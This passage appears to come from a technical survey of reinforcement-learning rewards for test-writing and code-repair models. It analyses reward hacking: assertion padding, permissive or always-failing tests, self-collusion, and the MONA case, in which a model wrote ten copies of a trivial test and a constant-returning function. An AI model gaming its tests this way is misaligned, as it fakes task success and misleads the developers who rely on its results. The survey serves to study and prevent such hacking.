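The third test could be a copy of the first. Its reward is zero, which becomes a deduction after the mean is subtracted. The second test receives almost the same deduction, although it detects two mutants that the first one missed. *Ockhamareto* calls both tests redundant. Detecting those two mutants raises the suite's quality by 0.016, so there is still some incentive to write the second test, but the offsets favour a few broad tests over many specialised ones.

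The offsets cancel out across tests but not across tokens. Every token in the first test gains 0.13, including those in any repeated assertion, so a longer test gains more in total. Mohsin and colleagues point out the same effect in their own method and note that dividing the credit by the assertion's length removes it.

In the training that produced the results below, the program could not reliably match the tests' text to tokens for about a third of the rollouts, so it gave every token in those rollouts the same advantage.

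### What the bonus and the credit changed

The main experiment trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on about 10,500 Python functions and evaluated it on 2,126 others, counting only the first five tests of each suite.

| Training | Mutation score | Tests counted | Tests that pass on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| GRPO on quality only | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
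| MIST-RL, reimplemented | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| with the size bonus only | 41.2% | 3.07 | 77.1% |
| with the credit per test only | 40.0% | 3.21 | 67.2% |
| with both | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

The full method detected far more mutants than MIST-RL with 44 per cent fewer tests. Its first test detected 33.3 per cent of the mutants, more than MIST-RL's first five together. It also led on four other benchmarks, including CodeContests, where the tests had to reject programmers' real incorrect submissions instead of mutants. There it scored 44.6 per cent and MIST-RL scored 32.4 per cent, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned which mutants the tool produces.

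The comparison is weakened by its MIST-RL figures, which come from a reimplementation on the same small model. The reimplementation scored 74.5 per cent on HumanEval+, close to the 74.03 per cent that Zhu and colleagues reported, but the starting model and the mutants were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. *Ockhamareto* also describes MIST-RL as producing one test per rollout, yet scores every method on a whole suite written in one response, which may have put MIST-RL at a disadvantage.

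According to the paper, the rise from 2.53 to 3.43 tests under plain GRPO shows that rewarding the mutation score alone cannot prevent bloat. But the rise may mostly mean that more suites ran. The untrained model and both rival methods wrote 12 to 16 tests per suite on average, so most of their valid suites would reach the cap of five. An average of 2.53 makes sense if about half the suites failed to run and counted as zero. The figures for the full method fit this explanation, since it wrote 3.02 tests per suite and about 85 per cent of its suites were valid, which multiplies to a figure close to the reported 2.60. On the other four benchmarks, plain GRPO left the count unchanged or slightly lower.

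A bonus for small suites, with no credit per test, more than doubled the mutation score. This may also be because more of the suites ran successfully. A short suite gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, and the share of tests that pass on correct code rose from 42.0 to 77.1 per cent.

A sweep over the bonus's weight gives some evidence on whether it matters in practice that poor one-test suites can earn the bonus. Each run used the same value for both of the bonus's coefficients and kept the credit per test.

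| Both coefficients | Mutation score | Tests counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 3.21 |
| 0.15 | 49.9% | 2.60 |
| 0.30 | 47.2% | 2.31 |

At the default weight, the policy did not collapse into one-test suites, and detection was better with the bonus. Doubling the weight lowered the mutation score by 2.7 points and reduced the test count, as would be expected if the policy were exploiting the loophole. With coefficients of 0.30, suite B would earn a total of 0.90 and beat suite C, at 0.70. The drop in mutation score is small, though, and part of the lower test count may again come from invalid suites. In a separate run with stronger credit per test, invalid suites made the count misleading. The average was only 2.18 tests, but 27 per cent of the suites were invalid, so the valid ones still had about three.

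A more visible side effect is that the trained model writes nearly the same number of tests for every function, even though the method removed the fixed penalty per test. The median suite has three tests, at least 90% have three or fewer, and the largest has six. Yet the same paper found that some functions benefit from ten or more tests, and for a few of them detection was still improving at twenty.

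The credit per test also made tests more likely to fail on correct code, which can lead a developer to reject a good program. As the credit's weight rose from 0 to 0.75, the share of tests that pass on correct code fell from 77.1 to 62.5 per cent. At the default weight of 0.5, this share was lower than under MIST-RL on four of the five benchmarks. On TestGenEval-Lite, which uses real software projects, it was 57.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent under MIST-RL.

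In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with suite size fixed. Their model reads a problem description and writes five tests, each with an input and an expected output. Copying a test gains nothing because the validity and correctness scores are always divided by five. A duplicate forfeits up to 0.08 that a new test could have earned, and it incurs a 0.01 penalty for repetition. A test with a wrong expected output gets no credit for rejecting faulty programs, but the model still earns a separate reward if its input could have exposed them.

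When Liang and colleagues removed both rewards for exposing faulty programs, correctness after 50 training steps was higher, at 47.04 against 40.66 per cent. But the model had moved towards inputs whose answers it could work out, and these could expose only 21.60 per cent of the faulty programs, down from 24.06 per cent before training. Rewarding harder tests helps only when the model can also predict the answers. The model trained without the two rewards got more expected outputs right, so it caught slightly more faulty programs than the model trained with them, 14.36 against 13.67 per cent.

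### Dividing credit among assertions

Credit per test is still coarse when a test contains many assertions. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024), a study of existing test suites, found that many assertions detected none of the mutants, while others in the same test detected many.

The model that Mohsin and colleagues trained repairs bugs in software projects. For each bug it writes a patch and a test for that patch. A program then makes faulty variants of the patch, some by fixed rules and some with the help of another language model, and adds wrong patches from the other rollouts in the group. Reference tests, which the policy never sees, confirm that these programs are wrong. Each one detected has a weight, and the assertions that detect it divide that weight equally:

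```
credit of assertion i = sum, over the mutants m that it detects,
                        of weight(m) / (number of assertions that detect m)

share of assertion i  = its credit / total credit of all assertions
```

The tokens in each assertion then receive extra advantage in proportion to that assertion's share. This bonus applies only if the rollout's advantage is positive and either the patch fixes the bug or the test detects every faulty program.

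If only one assertion detects a mutant of weight 1, it gets a credit of 1. If the suite contains n copies of that assertion, each gets 1/n, so the total is still 1. First-detection credit also gives a total of 1, but all of it goes to the first copy.

The rules differ more when assertions overlap. In the leap-year example, with all weights set to 1, the assertion on 2024 detects two mutants. The one on 1900 also detects two, one of which 2024 detects as well, and the one on 2000 detects the fourth mutant. Adding a copy of the 2024 assertion at the end changes the credit as follows:

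| Assertion | First-detection, no copy | Split, no copy | First-detection, with copy | Split, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1.50 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 1900 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2024 again | – | – | 0 | 0.83 |

Under split credit, the two copies together earn 1.67, slightly more than the 1.50 that one earned alone. The extra credit comes from the assertion on 1900, because the copies now receive two of the three shares of the mutant that all three assertions detect. With n copies the sum is 1 + n/(n+1), which approaches 2, the total weight of the mutants that the copied assertion detects. Copying never increases the test's total credit, but it can shift credit away from a different, more useful assertion.

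First-detection credit has the opposite fault, since it depends on order. The assertions on 2024 and 1900 each detect two mutants, but the one that comes first earns twice as much. Averaging first-detection credit over all possible orders gives the split rule. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, as do Mohsin and colleagues.

First-detection credit, in the form *Ockhamareto* uses, is the stronger tool against padding because a copy falls below the suite's average and loses probability relative to the other tests. In the split scheme, the extra is never negative, and a copy in a successful rollout gains the rollout's full advantage plus a fraction of the extra. The median number of assertions per test rose from 0 to 11 when training started from a model already fine-tuned on examples, but reached only 5 when it started from the original model. The tests covered three of five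 fault types in both cases, so some of the additional assertions may be redundant, although they may also check different faults of the same type.

The split rule also needs information that an ordinary test run does not provide, because a test stops at its first failing assertion. The harness must run each assertion separately to find which others would have failed. Otherwise it records only one assertion per mutant, and the rule reduces to first-detection credit. In Mohsin and colleagues' worked example from real rollouts, the harness recorded which faulty variants the test detected but not which assertion detected them, so the example cannot confirm how the credit worked in practice.

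### Testing the parts of the reward

A rollout earns 3 points if its patch fixes the bug. Its test can change the score by −0.5 to 1.5 points, and well-placed edits and a good order of work can add up to 0.6. A correct patch therefore always outscores a wrong one, however good the wrong one's test is. To see what each part of the reward contributed, Mohsin and colleagues trained several versions from the same starting model and tested them on 270 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects. Precision here is the share of patches passing the model's test that are correct.

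| Reward | Bugs fixed at first attempt | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| no reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| correct patch only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| plus a score for the whole test | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| plus equal credit for all assertions | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| plus split credit (full reward) | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| full reward with credit shuffled | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| full reward, uncaught errors count as detections | 39.6% | 33.0% |

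Most of the gain in precision came from scoring the test as a whole. Split credit added 3.3 points, while equal credit added none and shuffled credit made precision worse, so the added gain depended on which assertions received the credit. The differences in bugs fixed are small. One percentage point is fewer than three bugs, and split and equal credit differ by only about four.

The full reward counts a faulty variant as detected only when an assertion fails. When uncaught errors also counted, the whole gain in bugs fixed over rewarding correct patches alone disappeared. This is probably because many faulty variants crash when called, so a test that calls the function and checks nothing would appear to detect them. Such a test also earns full marks for line coverage.

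This lets a test that always fails score well, because it "detects" every faulty program. By the published numbers, the penalty for rejecting correct patches is too small to prevent this, although Mohsin and colleagues say it does. If the patch is correct, a test that runs the patched lines and ends in `assert False` earns 1 for detecting everything and 0.5 for completeness, then loses 0.25 for the false rejection. Its total is 1.25, while an honest test that detects half the faulty programs earns 0.5. The trick fails only if the harness also requires the test to pass on the model's own patch, and the formula contains no such condition. The model evidently did not learn this trick in training, since the final tests accepted 80 per cent of the correct patches in a fixed collection. Perhaps the starting model never wrote such tests, so training had nothing to reinforce.

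Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler version of the problem appeared. Assertions earn credit for detecting wrong patches, but there is no deduction when they reject correct alternatives. For example, an assertion that checks the exact wording of an error message detects a variant that changes the wording, but it also rejects a sound repair with a different message. The penalty for false rejection applies to the whole rollout rather than to the assertion responsible. When they added a deduction for individual assertions, acceptance of correct alternatives rose from 78 to 84 per cent, and rejection of wrong patches rose slightly, from 87.4 to 88.0 per cent. They tried this only as a side experiment, so the main results do not include it.

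Cheng and colleagues measured the same drawback in suites optimised on mutants. When used to check an agent's changes to its own code, their suites rejected 59.9 per cent of the changes that altered behaviour, compared with 25.3 per cent for the projects' existing tests. They also rejected 10 of 253 harmless changes, while the existing tests rejected none. Tests of this kind require exact details such as separators and default values, so they are sensitive to both small faults and harmless variation.

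The effectiveness of these rewards also depends on the mutants. When Mohsin and colleagues trained a model only on mutants made by fixed rules, it learned to detect every mutant on all the training bugs, but its tests caught only 66 per cent of new ones. Adding mutants written by a strong language model lowered detection on the training bugs to 88 per cent but raised detection of new ones to 85 per cent.

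## Models graded by tests they write themselves

The test writers described so far worked against code or reference tests that someone else supplied. In other training methods, the model writes both the programs and the tests, and its tests can determine the reward for its code. When they do, the easiest way for the model to earn reward is to write easy tests.

Suppose a model writes a leap-year function and one test, and earns a reward of 1 if the function passes. A wrong function that returns `year % 4 == 0` fails the strict test `assert is_leap(1900) == False` but passes the permissive test `assert is_leap(2024) in (True, False)` and earns the reward.

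| | Strict test | Permissive test |
|---|---|---|
| Right program | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong program | 0 | 1 |

A model that writes the right program 30 per cent of the time earns 0.3 on average with the strict test and 1 with the permissive one. Getting better at programming, say from 30 to 40 per cent, would add 0.1 to its reward, whereas relaxing the test adds 0.7. (A model that writes its own formal specification can do the same by choosing a weak one that is easy to prove.)

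### Ten copies of one test

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set up an experiment in which this could happen. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it. In a second step it saw the problem and its own tests, and wrote the function. The model already solved such problems well, so the prompt told it to be a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, which left training something to improve. The reward had six parts:

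| Step | Part | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| tests | quality, scored by a fixed language model | average over the tests: 1 if the input is valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one holds, 0 if neither |
| tests | number | 1 − 0.1 × (difference from ten) |
| tests | format | −0.1 if there is no test code |
| code | correctness | share of the model's own tests that pass |
| code | length | −0.002 per character |
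| code | crash of the test environment | −1 |

The reward for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the reward for the code. The grader kept only the first ten tests. By design, the language model's quality score did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward from writing the tests and then the code, so the model is also rewarded for writing tests that raise the later code's score. After 300 to 400 training steps the code had improved, but the tests were already narrow. For a problem that asked for the first and last letter of every word to be capitalised, every test input was a single word or an empty string. After about 500 steps the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests checked that `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` came back unchanged, and the solution was `return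 A`. Later the model settled on ten copies of a test and a function that returned a constant. Across ten training runs, the measured reward was high but the score on held-out tests was low.

This is a recorded case of assertion padding, which Zhu and colleagues guarded against in MIST-RL but did not report seeing. The rule on the number of tests limited the padding to ten copies, but it also rewarded the model for writing them, and there was no penalty for duplicates. A model that submitted its trivial test only once would have lost 0.9 of the reward for the number of tests, or 0.09 after weighting. The rule did not limit the number of assertions inside each test.

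Farquhar and colleagues call the length penalty small, yet they put it at 0.2 to 1.0 for typical answers, and the reward for passing every test is 1. They think the penalty probably strengthened the hack, because `return A` is shorter than `return sorted(A)`. In the leap-year function, the full rule is 50 characters longer than `return True`, which lowers its reward by 0.10. If all ten tests check that 2024 is a leap year, both programs pass them all and the wrong one gets a higher reward. The penalty applied only to the code, so writing the same test ten times did not increase it.

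The variant that gives the paper its name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), keeps all of these rewards and changes only which step they reach:

```
ordinary:  the test-writing step maximises  reward(tests) + reward(code)
MONA:      the test-writing step maximises  reward(tests)
```

In practice the training program splits each rollout into two separate one-step episodes, so the reward for the code doesn't reinforce writing an easy test beforehand. With MONA the model earned less measured reward but scored better on the held-out tests, and it solved the sorting problem with `sorted(A)`. Models under both kinds of training came across the hack during exploration, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

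MONA does not reward varied tests, though. Ten correct copies of a trivial test earn the full reward for the test-writing step, so any variety has to come from the starting model. Trivial tests are also the easiest to get right, so a longer training run might drift towards them, as Liang and colleagues' test writer drifted towards inputs whose answers it could work out. MONA also does not stop the model from hard-coding the expected outputs in the second step, because that hack needs no preparation in the first.

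In another experiment, on loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and measuring the result, and the hacking came back. The score for the tests therefore also has to come from judging the tests themselves, not from how the code does on them. This discards a lot of information, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present-day systems. The methods below do use the results of running code, and try to keep the model from gaining reward by writing easy tests in other ways.

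### Paying a test for separating right from wrong programs

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CURE, in which one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program earns reward only for passing tests that came with the problem, so the model cannot increase its programs' reward by writing easy tests. The method also needs a rule for rewarding the tests.

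A good test puts right programs ahead of wrong ones in the number of tests passed. CURE's reward follows from three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a test the model writes is correct.
- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

Run one right and one wrong program on a new test. If the test is correct, the right program passes and the wrong one passes with probability p_01, so the right program gains 1 − p_01 on average. If the test is incorrect, the right program fails and the wrong one passes with probability p_00, so the right program falls behind by p_00. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected lead per test:

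```
μ = p_u × (1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u) × p_00
```

If μ is positive, enough tests will almost always put the right program ahead. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of a wrong ranking that shrinks as e^(−μ²m/8), where m is the number of tests, so halving μ quadruples the number of tests needed for the same guarantee.

Here is μ for two kinds of test, with invented probabilities:

| | Strict | Permissive |
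|---|---|---|
| correct (p_u) | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| wrong program passes a correct test (p_01) | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| wrong program passes an incorrect test (p_00) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| μ | 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53 | 0.049 − 0.002 = 0.047 |

The simplest alternative is to reward a test whenever all the correct programs pass it. This reward estimates only p_u, so permissive tests score higher, at 0.98 against 0.70, even though the bound implies that it would take over a hundred times as many of them to reach the same reliability. The model is less likely to write a wrong expected output for an easy input, so training pushes it towards easy inputs.

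CURE estimates μ for each test from the group of programs. A test that every right program passes earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. A test that any right program fails loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. (The printed formula multiplies over all the programs instead of only the right ones, which would mean that no test ever earned a positive reward. The description in words is clearly what Wang and colleagues intend.)

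Suppose that of 16 leap-year programs, ten implement the full rule, two omit the 400-year clause, and four check only divisibility by 4. The tests that came with the problem check 2023, 2024 and 1900, so the grader labels the first twelve programs right.

| New test | "Right" programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_leap(1800) == False` | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | +4 |
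| `is_leap(2028) == True` | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| `is_leap(2000) == True` | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 | −4 |

The permissive test on 2028 rightly gets no reward. But the test on 2000 gets the lowest reward of the three, even though it is correct and finds a fault that the supplied tests miss. CURE can train a model to write tests as strict as the supplied ones, but it penalises a test for rejecting programs that the supplied tests wrongly accept.

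The rule may also fail on hard problems. If none of the 16 programs is right, every test trivially meets the condition that all the right programs pass it. Read literally, the rule then gives the highest reward to a test with an impossible expected output, because all 16 programs fail it. The training code may well skip such problems.

Wang and colleagues compared the full reward with the simple one in 100-step runs on a 14-billion-parameter model. With the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2 per cent of correct tests and 14.7 per cent of incorrect ones. With the full reward, the figures were 36.5 and 9.1 per cent. The simple reward made tests more permissive but did not reduce them to `assert True` within 100 steps.

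Test accuracy rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points over full training runs, but a model could achieve that by writing easier tests. Using the tests to choose between programs gives more useful evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 candidate programs per problem, selecting one with tests from a small CURE-trained model yielded a correct program 5.5 points more often than selecting with GPT-4o-mini's own tests.

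### A length penalty on the reasoning behind a test

That small model, based on Qwen3-4B, reasons at length before it writes a test, and CURE changes the reward to shorten the reasoning. For each test with an above-average reward, CURE replaces the reward with the median response length minus that test's response length. For every other test, it uses the median minus the longest response length among the above-average tests. It then rescales these values without changing their signs.

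This rule does not guarantee good tests a positive reward, although Wang and colleagues say they keep one. If five good tests took 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, they would receive +2,000, +1,000, 0, −2,000 and −4,000. Every poor test would also receive −4,000, the same as the longest good test. Among good tests, the reward also does not depend on how many wrong programs each one catches, so a short test that catches slightly more than average earns more than a long one that catches them all.

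Responses shrank to 64.8 per cent of their original length. Accuracy in choosing among 16 programs still rose on all five benchmarks (from 78.1 to 82.0 per cent on LiveBench), so the penalty did no visible harm in 50 training steps.

### Information gain with a sign condition

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, give the drift towards easy tests a name, "permissiveness collapse". They attribute it to rewards that depend on which programs a test accepts, and not on what the test reveals about their quality. Their method, CoVer, also uses one model for both roles and grades its programs by the tests supplied with the problem. Each program gets a score y, the share of those tests that it passes. A new test then earns:

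```
reward = I(E; y)   if Cov(E, y) > 0
         0         otherwise
```

E records which programs pass the new test. The mutual information I(E; y) measures how much knowing whether a program passes reduces uncertainty about its score. A test that every program passes or every program fails provides no information and earns 0. Mutual information alone would reward a test that accepts bad programs and rejects good ones, since those results are also informative. The covariance condition excludes such tests by requiring that better programs tend to pass.

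CoVer uses a graded score because early in training hardly any program passes all the supplied tests. A right-or-wrong label would be the same for every program, so no test could earn a reward. The graded score rewards a test that separates a program passing 6 of 7 supplied tests from one passing 2 of 7.

The sign condition checks only the overall tendency, and this leaves room for incorrect tests. Take four programs, with invented scores:

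| Program | Score y | Correct test | Incorrect test | `assert True` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.0 | pass | fail | pass |
| second | 0.6 | fail | pass | pass |
| third | 0.6 | fail | pass | pass |
| fourth | 0 | fail | fail | pass |
| Reward (bits) | | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 |

The incorrect test gets the highest reward even though it rejects the only correct program. It splits the group evenly, and the covariance is slightly positive because the fourth program is so bad. This could happen when two programs share a mistake that also appears in the test's expected output, which is plausible when one model writes the programs and the test. CURE's rule would give the correct test +3 and the incorrect one −2.

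Small groups also inflate the reward, even when scores are discrete, although Nunez and Najafirad say that discrete scores make a correction unnecessary. If 16 programs all had different scores, any test that split them eight and eight would earn a full bit, even if the split were random, and about half of such splits would meet the sign condition.

CoVer filters out copies before it computes rewards. The model writes 32 tests, and the program keeps 16, preferring valid tests whose inputs and pass/fail patterns differ from the others. Dropped copies receive neither a reward nor a penalty.

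On five benchmarks, CoVer raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt from 30.2 to 35.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 42.9 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. The comparison lists CURE at 34.5 and 42.1 per cent, the same figures as in CURE's own paper. But the two evaluations used different numbers of problems from two of the benchmarks (239 and 467 for CoVer, 200 and 500 for CURE), so CoVer's lead of about one point is weak evidence that information gain is the better reward.

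### Two models with opposed rewards

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term self-collusion for a model writing trivial tests to make its own code look good. The risk is greatest when the model can read the code while it writes the tests. Earlier methods hide the code during test writing, but the tests then tend to miss faults specific to that code. Code-A1 instead trains two models from the same starting point. One earns reward when its code passes tests, and the other earns reward for writing tests that the code fails. The test writer gains nothing when the code passes, so it can safely be shown the code.

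A test writer that earned reward only for failures could write impossible tests, so the reward also includes validity:

```
difficulty = 1 − (share of the new tests that the code passes)
reward     = α × (share of tests that are valid) + (1 − α) × difficulty
```

A valid test runs without error, does not duplicate another test in the suite, and has the correct expected output, which the grader checks against a known solution. If only the expected output is wrong, the grader corrects it and still runs the test on the code. Each suite must contain exactly five tests, so the model cannot submit just one safe test or a large number of guesses.

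Two invented test suites show the effect of the weight α. In the strict suite, 60 per cent of the tests are valid and the code passes half of them. In the permissive suite, all the tests are valid and the code passes all of them. The last column gives the results of using the method to train models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| α | Strict suite | Permissive suite | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
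| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | unstable training; hard tests came about by chance; test score 3.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | best code and best tests; test score 7.14 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | trivial tests, inflated rewards for the code |

The test score is the share of correct tests multiplied by the mutation score, expressed as a percentage. At α = 0, the test writer earns no extra reward for predicting outputs correctly, because the grader corrects any wrong ones.

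The balance at 0.5 depends on how good the code is. If the code passed 70 per cent of the strict suite instead of half, that suite would earn 0.45 and the permissive one would earn more. The "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier code failed, further weakens the incentive to write hard tests. Once a problem has entries in it, difficulty becomes half of (pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1), so each extra failure counts half as much. In the example, the permissive suite would then earn more even if the code passed only half of the strict one. The store does help the code model, whose average score on three benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 55.78 per cent without it.

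The results fit this weak pressure. With five tests, Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter test writer had a mutation score of 53.14 per cent, below the 55.57 per cent of a single model that wrote both code and tests. The order was the same at the two smaller sizes, so opposing the two models did not make the tests stricter by this measure. Code-A1 led on the combined score because more of its tests were correct. Its code scored between 0.3 and 1.5 points higher than the single model's. This comparison does not measure self-collusion, because the single model could not see its code when it wrote the tests. The evidence for collusion comes from MONA's experiment.

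### What each method takes as ground truth

Two further methods differ mainly in what they use to decide whether a test is correct. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which also trains two opposed models and checks each test against one known solution. To stop a suite with a single trivial test from scoring full marks for validity, UTRL divides the number of valid tests by a minimum count if the suite is smaller than that. With a minimum of ten, one trivial test scores 0.1 instead of 1. Ten copies of that test would score 1 again, as in MONA's experiment, because the formula counts duplicates. Only the other part of the reward, for rejecting faulty programs, gives the model a reason to write different tests.

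*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without supplied tests or solutions. It runs all of the model's programs on all of the model's tests, then uses a selection rule to pick a group of programs that agree with one another and with the tests, which it treats as correct. A test earns 1 if a program from that group passes it, plus λ times the share of that program's mutants (altered copies) that fail it, where λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. Without the mutants, `assert True` would earn full marks.

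Taken literally, the formula also allows an always-failing test, as the reward of Mohsin and colleagues did. At the start of training, `assert False` loses the first point but earns 1 for the mutants, the same total as `assert True`. By the end of training, it earns 1.5, as much as a correct test that detects a third of the mutants.

| Method | What decides whether a test is correct | What grades the code | Needed for each training problem |
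|---|---|---|---|
| MONA's experiment | a language model that reads the test | the model's own tests | nothing further |
| CURE | programs that pass all supplied tests | supplied tests | a set of tests |
| CoVer | no direct check, only the link with scores on supplied tests | supplied tests | a set of tests |
| Code-A1 | a known solution | generated tests, corrected where necessary | a solution |
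| UTRL | a known solution | generated tests that the solution passes | a solution |
| ZeroCoder | agreement among the model's programs | the same agreement | nothing |

CURE needs no ground-truth code, as claimed, but it still needs tests for every problem, and a shortage of good tests is a main reason for training a test writer. A known solution is better for checking strict tests. In the leap-year example, the known solution returns True for 2000, so Code-A1 and UTRL would accept the test that CURE penalises. But a known solution can't show whether a test is strict, so both methods need a separate reward for strictness.

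Agreement between programs is the weakest check on correctness, because programs can share the same mistake. Fan and colleagues found that a fixed selection rule becomes less reliable as the model changes during training. Without labels, their method improved the code of a 7-billion-parameter model by 14.5 per cent over the starting model. Adjusting the selection rule with as few as ten labelled problems raised the gain to 21.6 per cent, close to the gain from fully supervised training.

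Ground truth may also be needed only once, to train the test writer. Wang and colleagues trained a different model, with 14 billion parameters, with tests from CURE's small test writer as the only reward. After 150 steps, that model had improved about as much as it did with supplied tests. Because the test writer stayed fixed, the new model could not make the tests easier, but it could still learn to exploit whatever they missed.

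## Repairs that change more than the bug requires

A repaired program can pass every test and still make work for the people who maintain it. Someone has to read each changed line, and a rewrite can break behaviour that no test covers. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) use the term "over-editing" for repairs that change more than the bug requires. In one example, changing one line fixes the bug, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions pass the same five tests.

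In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) examined whether training a model to pass tests increases unnecessary editing. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on Python programs with one faulty line each. The model saw the program and a description of the problem, but not the tests, and received a reward of 1 if its revised program passed them all. After the pass rate levelled off, the mean edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The share of 200 bug-free programs that the model returned unchanged also fell, from 30.8 per cent at the start of training to 20.5 per cent at the end.

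### Why the tests miss both changes

Suppose the last clause of the leap-year function uses `year % 500` instead of `year % 400`. One rollout corrects only the number, while another also adds seven lines of input validation. Both functions pass every test, so both rollouts earn a reward of 1 and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

Every training task contained a bug, so returning the code unchanged always failed, and the model seems to have learned to change code even when it is correct. Adding correct programs to the training set under the same reward would have helped little, since an unchanged program and a harmless rewrite both pass the tests. The prompt also contributed, because it described even the bug-free programs as buggy. With a different prompt, which included an instruction to check for a bug first, the untrained model left 68.3 per cent of correct programs unchanged and the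 model trained on tests left 51.4 per cent unchanged.

The edits grew during training, although a reward that ignores edit size should not push it in either direction. Larger edits were not more likely to pass. In the untrained model, small edits had a weak positive correlation with passing (0.13). Perhaps the model drifted towards rewriting because nothing penalized it. The growth did not carry over to held-out tasks, where the mean edit fell from 15.3 lines to 13.8 after training, although a smaller share of those lines was necessary.

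Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to repair code in Verilog, a hardware description language. Rewarding correctness alone raised the pass rate on their benchmark from 57.4 to 68.4 per cent, but the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7 to 8.5 per cent.

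By the criterion in the first section, these oversized repairs are mostly a side effect that the reward does not penalize, not reward hacking. Zhan and colleagues asked for minimal edits in their prompt, so an unnecessarily large repair does not fully meet the request. But deleting the extra lines would not change the reward, and the repair works for reasons unrelated to the grader. It would be hacking if the model used a rewrite to exploit a gap in the tests. The results on correct code fit this reading, since training on tests made the model edit more correct programs but break slightly fewer of them (17.8 per cent, down from 19.3).

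### Giving credit for the lines that fix the bug

PreciseCoder keeps the test reward and adds a score for the edit. A program splits the model's edit into blocks and matches them with the blocks of a reference repair. It then swaps each of the model's blocks into the reference repair and runs the tests. If the tests pass, that block has repaired its fault.

```
recall    = faults repaired / all faults
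precision = needed lines / all edited lines
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

reward    = 2/3 × (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F1
```

The needed lines are the smallest part of each block that still repairs the fault, up to a limit slightly above the length of the reference repair. A program that passes all the tests automatically gets a recall of 1. In the leap-year example, the one-line repair earns a reward of 1. The repair with seven extra lines has a precision of 1/8 and an F1 of 0.22, so it earns 0.74.

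Zhan and colleagues standardise the test and F1 terms separately within each group before combining them. A passing and a failing rollout then differ by at least 2 on the test term and, in a group of six, by at most √12 (about 3.46) on the F1 term. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the minimum test gap is 1.33 and the maximum F1 gap is 1.15, so a passing rollout always has a larger advantage than a failing one.

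The table gives results on 1,205 held-out bugs and 1,512 bug-free programs.

| Model | Training | Pass rate | Precision | Lines edited | Bug-free programs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | none | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| | tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| 9B | none | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% |
| | tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% |
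| | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
| 27B | none | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| | tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

The edits became much smaller with little change in the pass rate. The 9B model's 1.4-point drop is within the variation between training runs, and the 27B model's gain comes from a single run. But in a separate sweep over the weight of F1, using ordinary GRPO, raising the weight from 0 to 1/6 lowered the 4B model's pass rate by 2.9 points. Raising it further had little effect.

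Versions of the reward with parts removed or recombined, all at 4B, show which parts matter:

| Reward | Pass rate | Precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests × precision | 52.6% | 63.1% | 3.3 |
| F1 alone | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| tests + precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| tests + recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| tests + F1, without automatic recall | 52.2% | 66.1% | 2.8 |
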